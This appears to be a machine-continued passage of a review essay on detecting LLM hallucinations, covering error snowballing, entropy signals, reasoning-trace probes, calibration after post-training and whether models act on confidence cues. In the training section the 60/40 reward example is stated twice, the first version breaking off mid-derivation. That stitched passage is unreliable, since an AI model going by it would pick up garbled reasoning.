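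A third theorem sets a minimum for the variance of factual states divided by the variance of hallucinated ones, and this minimum rises with the number of valid answers. The measured ratios showed the opposite trend. They ranged from 1.82 to 10.00 on questions with one right answer, but only from 1.01 to 1.45 on summaries, which have countless valid versions.

The test for a basin was how well distances to the average right and average wrong states separate right answers from wrong ones. For three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.98 on HaluEval questions, 1.000 on the multi-step questions in MuSiQue and 0.66 to 0.68 on summaries. The prompt templates insert the answer from the dataset, and the perfect MuSiQue scores came from layers 1 and 3, so differences in wording are a likely explanation, as they were in PARALLAX. The pattern across tasks also reversed in a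 larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.571 on HaluEval and 0.944 on TruthfulQA, where the theory expects right and wrong states to overlap.

A basin has to trap the states that enter it, so two well-separated groups would not be enough to show one. Cherukuri and Varshney report how often states escaped for only one model on one dataset. In a test on five prompts, they also pushed hidden states toward the average wrong state during generation and found that the probability of hallucination rose. But that probability came from a classifier trained on hidden states, which would naturally respond to such a push. For now, the attractor is an analogy that is useful for suggesting experiments.

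### Do false claims lead to more false claims?

An early fabrication can cause more errors in a longer answer. In 2024, Muru Zhang and colleagues described "hallucination snowballing", in which a model makes a false claim and then supports it with other claims that it could recognize as false in isolation. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that this effect grows with model size. In that study, Qwen3 models wrote long answers about 401 topics, and Claude used web search to label each factual claim as supported or unsupported.

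The main comparison uses only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for topic difficulty. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported immediately after a supported claim and immediately after an unsupported one. The odds ratios are calculated from the rounded shares.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
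|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 | 2.4 |

The ratio rose with each increase in model size, but from 1.7 billion parameters upward this was mostly because larger models made fewer false claims after a true one. The difference between the two error rates stayed at about 20 points, and the odds ratio barely moved. The 8B model was wrong after a false claim about as often as the 1.7B model was after a true one. With greedy decoding on 32 of the prompts, the ratio did not rise steadily with size; it was 1.43 for the smallest model, peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and was 1.79 for the 14B model.

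Errors also became more common toward the end of an answer. The estimated error rate rose from 11 percent at the start to 28 percent at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63 to 72 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. When Chakrabarti claims that reliability gets worse with size, he means that the relative increase is much larger for the bigger model. The bigger model still made far fewer errors at both the start and the end.

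These ratios do not show that one false claim causes the next. Suppose that half of an answer covers an easy subject, on which 10 percent of claims are false, and the other half covers a hard one, on which 70 percent are false. Even if no claim influences another, 62.5 percent of the claims that follow a false claim will be false, compared with 25 percent of those that follow a true one, ignoring the one pair of claims where the subject changes. The resulting ratio of 2.5 is higher than any in the table. Keeping only mixed answers does not remove this effect, because the answer in this example is mixed.

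### What happens to entropy after the first false claim

Chakrabarti also followed the signals from token to token. At the start of the first false claim, the entropy of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.57 to 1.39 nats, then lost half of the increase within 0.2 tokens. Chakrabarti compares this with how unevenly the model disagrees with a larger one, Qwen3-14B. For a possible next token $x$, the disagreement is

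$$\delta(x) = \ln p_{\text{model}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{larger}}(x)$$

Chakrabarti calls the spread of $\delta$ over the model's possible next tokens "decoding risk". The standard deviation of $\delta$ rose from 0.75 to 1.51, then took 4.4 tokens to lose half of that increase. So for a few tokens, the model's predictions looked settled but still differed from the larger model's.

This difference does not last long. In Qwen3-8B, entropy settled 11 percent above its earlier level and the disagreement 9 percent above. In the three smaller models, entropy was clearly more elevated than the disagreement. Answers in a related experiment had about eight claims in 256 tokens, so the next claim usually begins about 30 tokens later. The temporary increase in disagreement has a half-life of 4.4 tokens, so 99 percent of it would be gone by then. This increase is therefore unlikely to explain a second false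 claim unless the claims are very close together.

Semantic entropy was lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run (0.167 versus 0.255 for Qwen3-8B). Chakrabarti takes this to mean that the detector can no longer detect false claims once the model has committed to one. But the detector compared each claim with 25 new answers to the original prompt, none of which continued from the earlier false claim. Each new answer could support, contradict or not address the claim, and the entropy measured the spread over these three outcomes. If a model invents a prize and then adds details about it, the new answers probably won't mention those details, and if none do, the entropy is zero. The score would then be low because the details are unusual, even if the model was unsure of them. Chakrabarti also doesn't report scores for true claims, which are needed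 to judge how well the detector works.

The best evidence that a few tokens can affect the rest of an answer comes from an intervention. Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside a smaller one and intervened where the larger model strongly favored a token that the smaller one underrated. This narrowed the spread of the disagreement between the models without changing its average. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention altered about 16 of 256 tokens, and the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell from 34.6 to 12.8 percent. Across six models, the relative reduction ranged from 35 to 74 percent. Widening the spread did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbance alone does not explain their improvement.

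However, the change still adds knowledge from the larger model even when the average disagreement stays the same, because it suppresses tokens to which the larger model assigns very low probability. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model afterward, and calls the result an upper limit for this kind of control.

A second version intervened only between two consecutive false claims. Chakrabarti reports that it prevented 33 to 39 percent of the second false claims in Qwen3-8B. The comparison group was 100 percent false because Chakrabarti selected only pairs in which both claims were false. According to the table above, generating the text after a false claim again, without intervening, would produce a true claim about half the time.

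### When the start of a reasoning trace beats the whole

Chakrabarti turned off the models' reasoning mode. When a model reasons for hundreds or thousands of tokens, it can go wrong long before it gives its answer. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start of a reasoning trace predicts failure better than the whole trace. They computed five measures of token uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They then used logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the average and maximum of each measure, over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens or over the whole trace.

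They describe two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the start of the trace best predicts failure. In persistent uncertainty, the model stays uncertain throughout, and the whole trace best predicts failure. Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 showed committed failure and 9 showed persistent uncertainty.

An average over the whole trace can do worse than an average over its start because it dilutes the useful part. Suppose that traces have 2,000 tokens, and that wrong traces have an average entropy of 0.6 in the first 400 tokens while right ones have 0.4. After that, right and wrong traces have the same average. Let individual traces vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each part, independently. The start alone then gives an AUROC of 0.92. Over the whole trace, the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, and the standard deviation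 is

$$\sqrt{(0.2 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.8 \times 0.1)^2} \approx 0.082$$

That gives an AUROC of only 0.63. If the difference of 0.2 lasted to the end, the whole trace would give 0.96, higher than the start alone. An early signal is therefore better when right and wrong traces differ mainly near the beginning and the later tokens vary for unrelated reasons. The full trace still contains the early information, and a detector that averaged the early and late tokens separately could use both.

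Thoria and colleagues found only small gains. In the committed group, the best early window raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.013 on average, and in most cases the confidence interval included zero. A case counted as committed only if an early window did better than the whole trace, so the definition guarantees their finding that the effect had the predicted direction in all 14 committed cases. Choosing the best of several windows also tends to produce a small gain by chance.

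The early peak also doesn't show that the model had committed to an answer. Researchers could test this by having the model continue many times from the same point and checking whether it always reaches the same wrong answer. Thoria and colleagues compared their signals with agreement among 15 separate traces on graduate-level science questions. Agreement worked much better, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42 for uncertainty within a single trace. Adding the uncertainty signals to agreement raised the score by 0.026 in the model classed as committed, and by 0.035 and 0.045 in the two with persistent uncertainty. If early commitment made agreement unreliable, we would expect the committed model to gain the most. It gained the least, although differences this small could be noise.

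### Movement in the hidden states

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found a signal that was strongest near the end of the trace. They measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next at each layer, and how far it moves from one layer to the next at each token:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1} \rVert$$

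The StALT score needs no training. It averages the first quantity over the trace, giving more weight to layers where the second is large. In reasoning models, right answers tended to come with more movement than wrong ones. The AUROCs below compare StALT with two baselines, entropy and the number of tokens, with shorter traces counted as more likely to be right.

| Model and dataset | Number of tokens | Entropy | StALT |
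|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Counting tokens does about as well as StALT in the Qwen3 models and much better in the last two rows. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length, so it measures more than length. The signal was weak in subjects such as history and law, where a wrong answer is more likely to involve a missing or invented fact. StALT also fell steadily when Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to the test problems, although accuracy rose slightly. Little movement therefore does not by itself indicate an error.

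### Later steps can repair an answer

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of errors in reasoning models, notes that a longer trace gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied traces in which a model reaches an answer, writes something like "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again. They split each trace at such words and trained a probe to predict whether each segment's answer was right, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of the segment.

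For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on the easier GSM8K problems but only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, so part of what it learned was specific to mathematics.

The probe also picked up a signal before the model had written the segment's answer. Its accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a segment and 79 percent at the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77 percent of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored nearly as well as the best probe. The early signal also may not be foresight, because the traces had about seven segments per problem and a later segment may only recheck an answer that the model has already written.

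When Zhang and colleagues ended each trace at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85 percent likely to be right, the model used 24 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 88.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent without early stopping. The model had often reached the right answer well before it finished.

They also tried stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, which gave an accuracy of about 82.5 percent in one setting. Letting the traces finish raised this to 88.6 percent, so on at least 6 percent of the problems, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. A model can therefore still correct an error it has already written, at least in mathematics, where it can redo the calculation. It may have nothing to check an invented date or book title against.

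Agents can commit to a plan in a similar way. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measured how similar an agent's hidden states become across repeated runs of the same task. High similarity can indicate that the agent has settled on a course of action, and can help decide when to resample or gather more evidence. According to the paper, however, similarity cannot replace an independent check of whether that course is correct.

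## Does training improve the signals or damage them?

Training produces reliability signals, and its stages reward different things. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the token that comes next. Later stages mostly reward whole responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and B is right 40 percent of the time, and nothing in the question reveals which. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its average pretraining loss is

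$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q = 0.6$, so pretraining favors a probability that matches the true frequency. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Suppose answer A to a question is correct 60 percent of the time and answer B is correct the other 40 percent, and a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$, which rises from 0.52 at $q = 0.6$ to 0.6 at $q = 1$. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward always answering A. Its accuracy improves, but its token probability no longer reflects its 40 percent error rate, and repeated samples all agree.

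### Why guessing pays

Good calibration does not prevent errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from other facts. It proves that a calibrated base model (one with only pretraining) will be wrong at least about as often as the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Repeated sampling would expose some of these errors, because the model's answers can vary. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it.

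Later training could teach the model to decline instead, but common scoring rules discourage that. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under those rules, any guess that might be right scores better on average than declining. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, for example, scores 0.3 points on average, while declining scores zero.

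They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p > t$. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.67.) An answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct then has an expected score of 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8, while one with an 80 percent chance scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average.

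The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, provided that developers train toward benchmark scores. It does not explain why the model's confidence would be misleading, because a model can make a guess that has a 30 percent chance of being right and still give it a probability of 0.3. Whether the confidence is misleading depends on what training does to the probabilities.

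### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and Kalai and colleagues reprint it. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

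One explanation for why base models are calibrated is that pretraining minimizes the loss, and miscalibration raises it. If a model were right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence was 70 percent, lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions would reduce the loss. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can tell from the question how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons at length before answering often cannot predict this distribution. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small plurality of their answers. Long reasoning can therefore disturb calibration even without reward training.

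Comparing versions of Mistral-7B helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and remained fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to example responses. It became clearly miscalibrated after direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration in DPO models.

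Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

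The direction is not the same in every experiment. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the options. For free answers, they used a version of P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. These are averages over seven tasks:

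| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Their table supports this only for DPO's AUROC, since calibration error fell with both methods. They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the effect of additional reinforcement learning rather than that of the first round.

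The gain from supervised fine-tuning is the clearest result. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, meaning the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2 to 52.5 percent. Fine-tuning also made it easier to set a useful confidence threshold below which a system would look up documents. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent, because most of its scores were near 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2 to 84 percent. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of judging answers, so these results don't show how well the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

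Another approach adds calibration to the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence without improving its AUROC. The model kept using a few high values, even on hard questions, and shifted between them until its average confidence matched its accuracy. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the gap between its predicted and actual success, and reports better calibration and performance on tasks with checkable outcomes.

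### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict whether it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), using ten open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a probe to each model's final layer and trained it together with small adjustments to the model's weights. Before the model answered, the probe had to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct option.

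They then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or merely how concentrated the answer was. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, they define consistency as

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. A predictor that follows accuracy should give very different values in the two cases, while one that follows consistency should give the same value.

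Yax and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar questions by keeping whole categories out of training. The medical test questions, for instance, covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin. After training, the correlation with accuracy on the held-out categories averaged 0.73 across models and datasets. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04, but this baseline is weak because the chat models received plain text without their usual chat format and had only five tokens to reply.

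On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It strongly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25 percent, the chance level. The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The held-out arithmetic category, easy multiplication, closely resembled the training questions, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again.

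The order of learning fits this explanation. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on science and medicine, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out categories. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions rather than a general way to recognize their mistakes. A probe in the middle of the network also followed consistency, so the result doesn't depend on reading the final layer, where the answer probabilities are easy to recover.

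Confident errors remain difficult because the training objective gives the model no reason to treat them differently from right answers unless it can tell them apart. Suppose that a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 questions, and that this option is right on 80 of them. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the other 20, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy:

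$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$$

The model should predict 0.78 for all 100 questions, including the 20 confident errors. That prediction is calibrated on average but useless for finding those errors. In arithmetic, the model can base its predictions on which kinds of calculation it gets wrong in similar questions. Its results on surgery questions are a much weaker basis for predicting whether it will get a particular ophthalmology question right.

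These studies show that supervised fine-tuning can improve both the ranking and the calibration of confidence on tasks like those in the training data. Training a model to predict its own accuracy also produces a measure of how settled its answer is, and this measure carries over to new subjects. Neither benefit extends to confident errors on unfamiliar subjects. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, refusal training was similarly limited and hardly carried over to associated errors.

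### What is left after controlling for confidence

Comparing two correlations cannot rule out a small signal of truth alongside consistency. A better test holds the model's confidence fixed and checks whether its hidden states still predict errors. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, does this with partial correlation. With a single control $z$, the partial correlation between a probe's score $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

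$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.55 with error, and low confidence has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and 0.7 with error. Confidence alone would then account for a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between the score and error. The partial correlation, which controls for confidence, is (0.55 − 0.42)/0.57, or about 0.23. It would be zero if the score's correlation with error were 0.42.

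This study measured the rank correlation between the probe's output and the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Controlling for the model's highest token probability and the length of its hidden state lowered the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282 in the smallest GPT-2, and by an average of 57.7 percent across 13 models from six families.

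Some of the remainder also comes from the output. Adding the entropy of the token distribution as a control lowered the GPT-2 figure further, to 0.196. In a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer, and also controlling for its predictions lowered the figure to 0.099. So the middle layers held some information that this network did not recover from the last layer, but much less than the raw correlation suggests. The loss on a Wikipedia token is a different target from the truth of an answer, so the 57.7 percent figure can't be applied to every probe in the literature.

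The size of the remainder varied widely within Pythia, a suite of models that share their training data and most of their training procedure. Six sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, had only 0.105 and 0.106, and a version of the larger one trained on deduplicated text had 0.100. Neither a more flexible probe nor a different layer raised them to the level of the others.

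Checkpoints saved during training show that the larger of these models once had the signal:

| Stage of training | Pythia-1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia-1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Around step 16,000 | Below 0.15 | Below 0.15 |
| End (step 143,000) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models lost the signal partway through training, and only the 1B model kept it after recovering. Both still kept getting better at predicting text, so ordinary measures of progress would not have shown that the signal had disappeared.

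This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the experiment cannot show whether depth, the number of heads or the combination matters. The repeated runs behind each figure retrained the probe, not the language model. Carmichael reports a probability of 0.036 that the two lowest values would fall on this pair of models by chance. But Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B also share a configuration, so the chance of the two lowest values falling on either matching pair is 2 in 28, or about 7 percent.

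Architecture also cannot be the whole cause. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, but their partial correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. The checkpoints show that a 24-layer, 16-head model can carry the signal. The evidence suggests that some combinations of architecture and training procedure fail to preserve it. Instruction tuning did little harm, changing the partial correlation by between −0.009 and +0.097 in the models tested. Post-training can therefore make a model's output overconfident while leaving this internal signal largely intact.

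A low partial correlation on Wikipedia text may not mean that hidden states are less useful for answering questions. In tests by Liang and colleagues, adding hidden states to output signals helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions about as much as it helped base Qwen2.5-7B, whose partial correlation is much higher (0.255).

The practical benefit of the remaining signal also looks small. Carmichael applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three question-answering tasks and flagged the riskiest 20 percent of answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by a confidence score that also flagged 20 percent of answers. Random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches 35 percent of errors, flagging 20 percent of answers at random catches a fifth of the remaining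 65 percent, or 13 percent of all errors. A signal independent of confidence can still fail to detect confident falsehoods. Among high-confidence answers on TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for the three models, where 0.5 is chance.

### Does a model act on the signal it receives?

Even an accurate signal helps only if it changes what the model does. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this effect separately from accuracy by supplying the signal themselves. They let reasoning models work on a question and then inserted one sentence at the end of the reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then either answered or called a tool for help. The two versions were identical up to the inserted sentence.

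All nine open models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt, on both sets of multi-step questions. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points.

The changes were poorly targeted. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed without help, or switched to answering directly on one it had solved. A median of 42 percent of the changes met this standard, only 2 points above random selection. Most changes were toward the tool, and the models could solve most of the questions unaided, so it is not surprising that most of the new calls were unnecessary. This makes the comparison with random selection more informative than the 42 percent alone. A few models did better, and Qwen3-4B reached 18.8 points above random on one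 of the two tasks.

A good signal could still be useful despite the poor targeting here. The inserted sentence was the same for every question and carried no information about whether the model was right, so a model could do better than random only by ignoring it selectively. A model that always obeyed the sentence would do no better than random in this experiment, but it would make excellent decisions if the sentence came from an accurate detector. The experiment does show that the models did little to check the sentence against their own ability. Without the sentence, their choices were slightly related to whether they were right, as they called the tool a median of 5.6 points more often on questions they had failed.

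The models also often answered by themselves when they could get help without penalty. Saxena and Upadhyay offered an expert that, according to the prompt, would return a correct worked answer, but the models still answered directly on 19 to 96 percent of questions, depending mostly on the task. The obvious next experiment is to let a probe or semantic entropy choose which sentence to insert. Wagner did something similar by using a probe to decide when Llama should challenge a question's assumptions.
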